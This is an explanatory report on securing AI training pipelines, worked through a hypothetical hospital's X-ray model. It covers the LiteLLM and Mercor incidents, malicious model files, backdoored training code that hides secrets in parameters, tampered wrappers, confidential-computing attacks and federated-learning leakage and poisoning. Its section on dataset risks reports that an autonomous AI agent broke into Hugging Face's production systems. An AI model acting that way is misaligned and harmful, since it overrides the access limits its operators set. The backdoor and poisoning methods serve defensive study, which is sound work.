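Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, was among the victims of the LiteLLM attack. It told Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were at work. It did not answer specific questions about what the attackers had taken.

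Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports the total only as the group's claim, while The Next Web presents it as Mercor's finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. That breakdown lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Nobody has publicly explained how Lapsus$ got from the LiteLLM attack to Mercor's files, though security researchers believe Lapsus$ works with TeamPCP, the group behind the malicious releases.

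The worst loss for Mercor's customers would be their training methods. A supplier that produces data for several AI laboratories has to know what each one wants, including how it selects examples and what instructions it gives to labellers. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. It remains unconfirmed whether the attackers obtained any laboratory's methods.

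On 1 April 2026 a resident of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor, alleging that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. Mercor has faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*. Plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored its contractors and shared their data.

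A laboratory could have pinned the version of every package on its own machines and still lost whatever data it had given to Mercor. The hospital group is in the same position with its labelling firm. If the firm stores 50,000 X-rays, their security depends on the firm's own software and on that of its suppliers.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

Some model files contain instructions that the computer carries out when the files are loaded. Python's traditional way of saving an object, called pickle, records the steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can include running any program. Loading a pickle file from a stranger is therefore as risky as running a stranger's software, even if the model inside works perfectly.

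One alternative to pickle is to store only the model's parameters. A list of numbers cannot run code, but the user then needs separate code to define the model's structure, and that code can be malicious too. Other formats describe the structure as text, and the loading program builds each part from its description. These formats can also be unsafe, because a description can name a part that the loading program should never build.

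Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five popular machine-learning libraries and five model-sharing sites, focusing on Keras and Skops, two tools that offered secure loading of complete models from text descriptions. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, all of which allowed a malicious file to run code. In one case, when a user switched on "safe mode" for an older type of file, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. The developers fixed all six flaws after the researchers reported them. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python.

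Scanners gave uneven protection. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users a combined label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious file for each of the six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. Three were labelled "Unsafe". Two were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported their format, and one never got a final label because a scanner did not finish. The site also labelled two harmless files "Unsafe" because they contained a type of component that attackers sometimes misuse.

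Such labels affect how safe people feel. The researchers asked 53 practitioners how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. Their average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but the change is large. Safe mode had several serious flaws at about that time.

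The number of malicious shared models is hard to estimate. Digregorio and colleagues cite a scanning company that had reported unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models by April 2025, and a separate study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring. The two counts are based on different methods, but results for the harmless files in the researchers' own test suggest that many warnings are false alarms.

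#### Safer formats

Good options now exist for files that contain only parameters. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a loading mode that accepts little besides numbers, and has used it by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. In earlier versions, a flaw in this mode let a malicious file run code. ONNX stores a complete model but allows only a limited list of operations, which makes an attack much less likely. It suits finished models better than models that a team wants to train further.

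A safe parameter file does not protect a user who also has to run the supplier's code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, checked the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required users to run such code, often because of an unusual design. They also cite a larger survey that found more than 45,000 model repositories across five sites with code that runs automatically. None of the five sites isolated that code from the rest of the user's computer.

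Datasets can carry the same risk, because some come with a program that unpacks or converts them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had used the company's processing of datasets to break into part of its production systems. Before loading the other hospital's X-rays, the hospital group should check whether the collection contains only images and labels, or also a script that its engineers would have to run.

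### Training code that hides private data in a model

Malicious code on a training machine normally needs an internet connection to send patient data to an attacker. Two papers from 2026 describe attacks that work without one. The code hides the data in the model's parameters, and the attacker can recover the data once the victim releases the model or lets people use it.

Li and colleagues studied a scenario in which a company downloads a language model with the supplier's code and fine-tunes it on private text, on a machine with no outside connection. The code searches the text for strings that resemble passwords or identity numbers and secretly trains the model to repeat them in answer to queries that only the attacker knows. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker can send these queries as an ordinary user.

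The researchers tested this on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They planted invented secrets in three sets of training text, where the secrets made up about 0.37 per cent of the tokens. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character was correct.

| Training task | Secrets recovered exactly | Task score, clean code | Task score, malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 98.4% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
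| Answering medical questions | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Summarising emails | 99.1% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

An earlier attack that relied on altered parameters instead of code recovered none of the secrets. The new attack worked about as well on three larger models, but when secrets made up 0.68 per cent of the tokens, it recovered only 67 per cent of them from the 3-billion-parameter model and 85 per cent from one with 8 billion. It also lengthened training by about 14 per cent, which an engineer could easily attribute to a slow machine.

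Four code scanners raised no alert. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro review the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and no review identified the attack. Li and colleagues accept that a specialist might find it by tracing the data flow through the code by hand.

Differential privacy stopped the attack completely at ε = 4, but it also removed more than half of what the model gained from fine-tuning. The supplier's code could also switch the protection off, because it runs inside the training program. The hospital could avoid this by applying differential privacy only with models whose code it trusts, but then it would not face this attack anyway. Removing passwords and patient numbers before training is more useful, since the code cannot hide data that is not in the training set.

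Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, built a malicious training toolkit for image classifiers. It copies some of the training images into parts of the model and prevents training from changing them. The rest of the model learns to work around the copies. Someone who later downloads the model and knows where to look can recover the images in under a second.

In the main tests, the researchers hid 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels, taken from collections of handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. They recovered all of them almost perfectly from three network designs, with an average similarity of 1.000 on a scale where 1 means identical. The pictures were still recognisable after the model's numbers were compressed to eight bits. Deleting 30 per cent of the parameters removed some of the colour, and further training after that added visible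 noise, but the faces were still recognisable.

At that size, 100 colour images take up about 1.2 million parameters, because each has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. The same space would hold 300 greyscale X-rays of 64 by 64 pixels, but fewer than five of 512 by 512, which is closer to what a radiologist could use. An attacker would therefore have to choose between more patients and more detailed images. The researchers also gave their classifiers wide final layers to make room for the images. With several narrow layers instead, accuracy could drop by more than 7 percentage points, which the hospital would probably notice in testing.

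The attack is particularly relevant to secure research platforms for health data, where staff check everything that leaves but cannot interpret a model's parameters. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help, because the hospital intends to release the model and the hidden images don't make the file larger.

To test whether people would notice the malicious code, Kim and colleagues gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students and asked them to train a face-recognition model. Five tried to inspect the code, and one identified the malicious part with help from an AI review tool. The students knew little about deep learning, so experienced engineers might do better, but a hospital's project team could well include people with similar training.

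### An altered wrapper around an intact model

A language model usually runs inside a wrapper, a program that adds instructions to the user's request and formats the answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the wrapper and its settings file but not the model's parameters. In their scenario, someone adds the altered files to a genuine model and republishes the package as if it were the original.

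The altered wrapper added harmless text, such as a banner, to the model's answers. The researchers tried it on 15 models, and on the five they studied most closely, the change appeared as intended in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. When they checked the signature on the model but not on the wrapper and settings, it still appeared in 75 to 82 per cent of cases. Signing the whole package blocks the attack.

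A wrapper handles every answer, so it can change any of them, and common checks overlook it. Scores on most standard tests barely moved when the wrapper added text, because the scoring software picked out the answer and ignored the rest. In the hospital, a wrapper could delete every sentence that recommends a follow-up scan, and a test that covered only the diagnosis would not detect the deletions.

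The experiment makes the attack look somewhat easier to hide than it would be in practice. The researchers' wrapper needed a secret key in the running system's settings to avoid detection, and an outside attacker would have to find a way to put it there. A wrapper without the key also worked but was easier to spot.

### What would have stopped each attack

Teams have four main ways to check what they receive. They can lock each file to an exact version, scan files for malicious content, keep a list of everything they use (a bill of materials), and ask for records of where each item came from and what was done to it (provenance records).

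| Attack | Fixed versions | Scanning | Bill of materials | Provenance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Stop them for teams that had fixed an earlier version | Likely to miss a brand-new attack | Shows which machines have them | Could reveal that they bypassed the official process |
| Model files that run code | Stop a later swap, not a file that was malicious from the start | Flagged three of six | Shows which projects use the file | Show who published it |
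| Training code that hides data | As above | Missed the language-model attack | Shows which models the code trained | Little help if the supplier is the attacker |
| Altered wrapper | Stop a later change if they cover the wrapper | Reduced the effect but did not stop it | Helps only if it lists wrappers | Could reveal that someone else republished the package |
| Breach at Mercor, for its customers | No help on the customer's machines | No help | Helps only if Mercor shares its own list | No help |

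#### Fixed versions

Fixing each dependency to a specific version takes little effort and would have protected many of LiteLLM's users. It is safest to record each file's hash as well as its version number, because someone who controls the supplier's account may be able to replace the file without changing the number. Waiting before installing new releases adds protection. A team that installed only releases at least a week old would have avoided the malicious versions, which were available for 40 minutes.

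Both measures delay repairs. The fixes for Keras's loading flaws came in new versions, so a team that stayed on an old version kept the flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. The hospital should therefore regularly review the versions it has pinned and exempt urgent security updates from the waiting period.

Hosted models are harder to control because, although the hospital can record which version it tested, only the supplier can keep that version running. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, and the team can run the same few hundred test cases every week to see whether the answers have changed.

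#### Scanning

Scanners are good at finding attacks that have already been described. They are worth running on downloaded models because they catch some attacks with very little effort, but a "Safe" label may only mean that no scanner could read the file. Scanners are also outside software, often with broad access. What happened to LiteLLM is a good reason to run them where they can read the code but not the passwords.

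#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials helps a team find affected software after an attack, though it does not stop the attack. On 24 March 2026, a team with a complete list could have searched it for LiteLLM, including copies that other tools had installed, while engineers without one had to search each machine.

For AI, the list also has to connect data to models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to about five billion pictures with captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where possible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all of those models, because no system recorded which ones had used the collection. They note that existing model descriptions and proposed bills of materials for AI cover individual items but do not link them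 across organisations. If the hospital learned that X-rays it had obtained elsewhere were poisoned, it would need such links to find every affected checkpoint.

#### Provenance records

Provenance records range from weak ones, such as a page on which the supplier describes the training data, to strong ones, such as a build system's automatically generated, signed record of the source code it used and the file it produced.

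A strong build record could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases. Cesarano and Monperrus assume that the legitimate build system produced the malicious file, so its signature would still have been valid. The maintainers say instead that the attackers bypassed the official process and left the public source code unchanged. Anyone who required proof of an official build would therefore have had reason to reject the files. Users could not rely on such proof in March, however, because LiteLLM began introducing it only after the attack. Comparing the package with the public code would also have revealed the malicious files. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its earlier versions and found no tampering.

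Even if the record of a model's training is signed, outsiders can rarely confirm it by repeating the training run. The record shows only what the supplier's system reported, and an attacker who controls that system can falsify the report. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking repeatable steps, such as data preparation and file conversion, separately, so that only the training itself has to be taken on trust.

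#### What rests on the supplier's word

The hospital can verify that a file has not changed since it was approved, that a package matches its public source code, and that a model performs well on the hospital's own X-rays. A radiologist can recheck a sample of purchased labels. But the hospital cannot tell from the files what text a language model was trained on, whether patients elsewhere agreed to share their X-rays, or whether the labelling firm has deleted its copies.

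The hospital has only the supplier's word on these points unless its contract gives it the right to inspect. The contract can also require the supplier to report breaches quickly and to name its own suppliers. These terms cannot recover stolen data, so the hospital should limit what it sends. For example, if a labelling firm receives 5,000 X-rays at a time and loses access to each batch when the work is done, a theft from the firm would expose one batch rather than a million images.

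## Separating the environment: restricted areas, confidential computing and federated learning

The hospital group can restrict its own staff as it does the labelling firm, by giving each person only the images and files their work requires. OWASP calls this segregation. An organisation stores its training data, test data, parameters and technical documentation in separate areas, and sets the access rules for each area based on its contents.

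Suppose 30 people work on the pneumonia model, and an attacker has an independent 2 per cent chance of taking over each person's account in a given year. If all 30 accounts can change the X-rays, the chance that the attacker takes over at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. If only five accounts can change them, the chance of taking over at least one of those five is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent.

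### Five areas in the hospital group

OWASP suggests separate areas for data from outside, data engineering, training, application development and operation. The hospital group could arrange them like this:

| Area | Who can read images | Who can change images or labels | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| External: deliveries from the other hospital and the labelling firm | Two data engineers | Nobody after delivery | Files that pass a scan, to data engineering |
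| Data engineering: cleaning and labelling | Five data engineers, and the radiologists who label | The engineers; radiologists can change labels only | The finished data set, to the training area |
| Training: approved images, training code, checkpoints | The training program, and two model engineers in logged sessions | Nobody | Test scores, and a signed model after approval |
| Application development: the software around the model | Application engineers, who see 200 sample images | Nobody | The finished application |
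| Operation: the live archive and the released model | Radiologists and technicians | Technicians and archive staff | Selected images and corrections, to data engineering |

Training runs can start only in the training area. The two model engineers may start one using code that a colleague has reviewed. They rarely need to open an image because the program reads the images.

Images move in one direction, from operation to data engineering to training. The archive sends out the selected X-rays itself, so the project no longer needs its account on the live archive. An intruder who takes over a data engineer's login can still copy the images in the data engineering area, but cannot reach the archive or the checkpoints from there.

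The hospital should check its data for poisoning inside the training area. If the check took place in data engineering, anyone with one of the five accounts could change the images afterwards. In the training area, a program copies in each delivery, records the hashes and runs the filter where an intruder with such an account can't reach it. The reasons for each rejection should go to one named reviewer, because sending a detailed list back to data engineering would help an attacker learn what the filter detects.

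The same reasoning applies to what OWASP calls training data distortion, which means adding noise to images or compressing them to try to spoil a trigger. Compression might smear a small bright mark enough to make it useless, but an attacker who can write to the images afterwards can add a new one. OWASP advises keeping the original images to test how much distortion to use. This matters for X-rays because compression can also blur the faint shadows of early pneumonia.

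None of this protects against a dishonest model engineer in the training area, so the hospital should keep that group small.

### Secure research environments

Health researchers already work under similar restrictions. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* describes trusted research environments, in which approved researchers analyse linked health records with names removed, and staff check every file before it leaves. These environments follow the Five Safes, a set of questions about whether the people, projects, settings, data and outputs are safe.

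A research environment of this kind resembles the hospital's training area, but it mainly exists to keep records confidential. A researcher who alters their own copy of the data usually spoils only their own study. In the hospital, altered data can change the results doctors get from a model for thousands of patients, so the hospital also has to control who can write to the training area.

Checking what leaves a restricted area is harder for models than for statistics. Staff can reject a table in which any number describes fewer than ten people, but no comparable rule exists for a file of parameters. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as a specialist activity. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for people who check such outputs, adds that nobody controls how others use a model once it has been released.

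*How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, sets out 28 recommendations for such projects and assigns each to a role, such as researcher or output checker. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. One option is to keep the model inside the restricted area and let users send it questions through a controlled system. The hospital could release its pneumonia classifier after testing and use that option for the add-on trained on radiologists' reports, which is more likely to repeat the contents of patients' records.

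### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects files in storage and on the network. A program training on a hospital's X-rays has to decrypt them first, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them in its memory. If the hospital rents the machine, that includes the cloud company. Confidential computing uses the hardware to protect data during processing as well.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current system with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. The customer's programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips.

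The hospital needs evidence that the rented machine really works this way before it sends any patient data. Attestation provides it in four steps:

1. The hospital sends its X-rays to the cloud in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The virtual machine starts, and the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs that hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
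4. The hospital compares the hash with the one it expects and, if they match, releases the key to the X-rays.

A valid attestation proves that particular software started on genuine hardware with the protection switched on, but not that the software is harmless. If the hospital's approved software includes a training library that hides patient data in the model, the hash will still match and the library will have full access to the images.

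The protection is meant to shut out the cloud company's administrators, its operating system and its other customers, but it does not stop someone who logs in to the virtual machine with a stolen hospital account. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that the protection covers only memory, so the hospital has to encrypt checkpoints separately before writing them to disk.

OWASP describes a different use: hiding training data and parameters from the model engineers themselves. The hardware alone won't do this. The hospital would also have to set up the virtual machine so that nobody can log in, let engineers submit reviewed code, and return only test scores to them.

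#### The cost on current chips

Asad and Grunseid trained models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also report unfavourable ones.

| Model and number format | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
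| About 43 billion parameters, of which each input uses only a part | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A 13 per cent increase in training time would extend a 30-day run to 34 days. The extra time comes from encrypting the data the chips exchange, while the calculations run at nearly full speed.

The hospital's classifier fits on one chip, so it would avoid that overhead, but it would have to load images through an encrypted connection. In one test, such a connection carried 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If the million X-rays take up 500 gigabytes and the program reads them all 20 times, loading would take about 48 minutes instead of three. That would add at most 45 minutes to a ten-hour run, or a little over $2 at $3 an hour.

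Older estimates of the slowdown were much higher. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger batches of data between the chips reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. Nvidia had not yet released the software needed to run the protection across several chips, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own programs. The B200 measurements are a much better guide to the slowdown a hospital would see now.

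These percentages leave out a slowdown that affects large developers, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine and the largest models train on thousands. The protection blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through each machine's processor. It also switches off the tools that show engineers which part of a program is slow, because those tools could reveal protected data.

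#### How researchers have broken it

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the protection on Intel and AMD server processors using a device that cost under $1,000 and recorded traffic between the processor and its memory. These processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers watched for repeated values and recovered a secret Intel key used for attestation, which let them sign false attestations for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without any protection.

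The attack requires physical access to the machine. AMD therefore treats it as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. The researchers advise customers to use machines in buildings they have reason to trust.

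A second attack, called Fabricked, works through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected memory on AMD servers and to forge attestations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at only 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That requirement does little to reassure a hospital that bought the protection to keep out the host's administrators. AMD released fixes for its server processors in November and December 2025, before the flaw became public in April 2026.

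Customers can refuse to send data to a machine unless its attestation shows the repaired version, but this check can fail on some hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the processors derive their attestation keys. With that secret, a host could falsely attest to updates it never installed.

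For the hospital group, confidential computing is still worth $2 a run. It makes spying harder for a curious administrator at a large cloud company, who would need either an unpatched flaw or time alone with the machine. But it is a poor reason to send X-rays to a cheap, unknown provider, which has the physical access that the $1,000 attack requires.

### Federated learning

Suppose the group's million X-rays come from 20 hospitals with 50,000 each. With federated learning, the hospitals can train one model together without copying their images to a central store. OWASP describes four steps, which the participants repeat many times:

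1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays.
3. Each hospital sends its changed parameters back.
4. The server combines them into a new model.

The usual way to combine them is a weighted average,

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

where θₖ stands for the parameters from hospital k, nₖ for its number of images and n for the total. Here every hospital has the same weight, 1/20.

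#### One large leak or many small ones

OWASP argues that federated learning makes it less likely that all the data leaks and more likely that some of it does. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, and a central store would have the same chance, the figures are:

| | One central store | 20 separate sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some data leaks | 2% | 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% |
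| Chance that all of it leaks | 2% | 0.02²⁰, about 1 in 10³⁴ |
| Average number of images leaked per year | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The average loss is the same in both cases, but a federated group would lose 50,000 images at a time instead of a million. That is an advantage if the harm grows faster than the number of patients, for example because criminals pay much more for a complete collection.

The comparison is unfair to federated learning in one respect, because the hospitals keep their archives whether or not they train a model and so already face the 33 per cent chance of a leak. Adding a central copy raises that chance to 1 − 0.98²¹, or 35 per cent, and adds the risk of losing everything at once. Federated learning avoids that extra copy. But if every hospital also sets up its own development store, each with another 2 per cent chance of a leak, the figure rises to 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per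 cent. Whether OWASP is right that more small leaks will occur therefore depends on how each site prepares its data.

The near-zero chance of losing everything assumes that breaches at different hospitals are independent, which is unlikely in practice. All 20 hospitals would probably run the same federated learning software. If that software had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a malicious release that copied every site's images, the chance of losing everything would be about 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 10³⁴. Small hospitals may also have weaker security than a central store. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 64 per cent, and the average loss would be two and a half times that of the central store.

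#### Recovering images from updates

The X-rays stay in the hospitals, but the updates can reveal them. Consider a model whose first layer multiplies each pixel value xⱼ by a parameter wᵢⱼ, adds the results and then adds another parameter bᵢ:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which shows how the error ℓ changes when that parameter does. For a single image, the gradient for wᵢⱼ equals the gradient for bᵢ multiplied by xⱼ. Anyone who has both can therefore calculate the pixel:

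xⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂wᵢⱼ) / (∂ℓ/∂bᵢ)

If the two gradients are −0.12 and −0.2, the pixel value is 0.6. Repeating the division for every pixel gives the whole X-ray.

A real update combines many images, which normally makes them hard to separate. OWASP warns that a dishonest server operator can get around this by manipulating the parameters the server sends out. The operator could make one part of the layer respond to only one image in the batch, so that the gradients for that part describe that patient alone. Recovery would be harder with the hospital's classifier than in this example, because its first layer is more complicated and it would send its update only after many training steps. The operator could still try, so the hospitals need to trust whoever runs the server.

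Each hospital can add noise to its updates, which reduces accuracy, as in other uses of differential privacy. Hospitals can also hide individual updates with secure aggregation. In its simplest form, two hospitals agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives two values that are meaningless on their own, but their sum is correct. If every pair of the 20 hospitals does this, the server can recover only the total.

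#### Poisoning by one member

A group with 20 members gives an attacker 20 places to poison the model. If 19 honest hospitals report that a parameter should rise by 0.1, and an attacker at the twentieth reports a change of −3.9, the average is (19 × 0.1 − 3.9) / 20, or −0.1. The attacker's single report makes the parameter fall by as much as the other hospitals reported it should rise.

The server can take the median instead, which is 0.1 here whatever the attacker sends. However, an honest hospital that treats most of the group's rare lung diseases may also send unusual updates, which the median would tend to ignore. Abtahi adds that attackers can keep their updates within the normal range, and judges existing robust averaging methods inadequate against the more sophisticated attacks.

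In one of Abtahi's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over one of 20 to 50 institutions that are training a pathology model together, and the model starts to misclassify rare cancers at all of them. Abtahi estimates that detection would take more than a year, because no institution can inspect another's data and the fault seems to come from ordinary joint training. The estimate rests on judgement, but the source would plausibly be hard to trace, since under federated learning the group has to ask the suspect institution to examine its own data. If the data were stored centrally, the group could check each institution's 50,000 images separately for signs of poisoning.

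Secure aggregation makes this worse because the server receives only the total, which doesn't show which hospital sent −3.9. The group has to decide whether it is more worried about a dishonest server or a dishonest member. Twenty hospitals with the same owner can reasonably trust their own server and let it inspect the updates, but twenty competing companies might prefer secure aggregation.

Federated learning also sends every hospital a copy of the latest model parameters in every round, so a thief can target the least protected of 20 sites. This risk may be acceptable for a classifier that costs $30 to retrain, but not for a model whose parameters are the owner's main asset.

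### What separation costs the people doing the work

Model engineers sometimes need to look at the data. If the classifier does badly on X-rays from one clinic, an engineer who opens ten of them may notice within a minute that the clinic's portable scanner prints a letter in the corner. With only test scores, the engineer could spend a week looking for the cause. The training area allows logged viewing sessions for such cases. In a federated project, the engineer would have to describe the problem to staff at the clinic and hope that they notice the letter.

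Approvals also take time. If each change to the training code waits one working day for a review, and the project needs 60 changes one after another, the reviews add 12 weeks. The hospital can shorten the delay by letting engineers experiment without review on synthetic or public X-rays and reviewing only the code that will run on patients' images.

People who find the rules unworkable tend to look for ways round them, such as borrowing a colleague's login or keeping a folder of images on a laptop. The listings of UK Biobank data show what can happen when someone lends a login, whatever their reason. A slightly looser rule that engineers follow may therefore protect patients better than a strict one they evade. The hospital could track how long people wait for access and how often they ask for exceptions, and treat a rise in either as a security problem.

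### What current rules ask of development

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on confidentiality and the manipulation of training data or pre-trained components. Poisoning usually happens before a system goes live, so a provider can't comply by protecting the live system alone. The article lets the provider decide how to divide and guard the development environment.

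The article doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying many of the high-risk duties were in force by the end of July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The later date probably applies to the pneumonia model, because EU law generally treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

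American guidance is more specific but voluntary. SP 800-218A, published by NIST in July 2024, adds AI to NIST's existing advice on secure software development. It tells developers to protect training data and parameters from unauthorised access and change, to monitor their development environments, and to check data for signs of poisoning before using it. NIST wrote it for generative AI and very capable general-purpose models, so it covers the hospital's report-drafting model better than its classifier. NIST is now adapting its general security controls for AI, and these have a broader scope.

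In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their foreign partners published guidance on securing data throughout an AI system's life. It recommends hashes, signatures, encryption, access controls and secure processing areas, and mentions federated learning as one way to protect privacy. It also advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the hospital extended that principle to checkpoints, it would guard each one as carefully as the X-rays used to train it.

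ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is voluntary too, though customers may require a certificate. OWASP finds that it mentions the security of development data only briefly. It identifies gaps in other ISO standards as well:

| Standard or subject | Gap, according to OWASP |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security | Does not explicitly cover the development environment |
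| ISO/IEC 27002, on security controls | Its rules on suppliers lack controls on where data came from |
| ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for AI | Does not describe how to detect malicious changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Treats data quality and provenance briefly, with the same gap on malicious changes |
| Confidential computing and federated learning | No ISO/IEC standard covers them yet as security controls for AI |

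The first criticism is somewhat too strong, because an annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists the control on separating development, testing and production. But the standard leaves each organisation to identify what it needs to protect. The hospital group could therefore obtain a certificate after listing its image archive but omitting its checkpoints, unless the auditor knew to ask about them.
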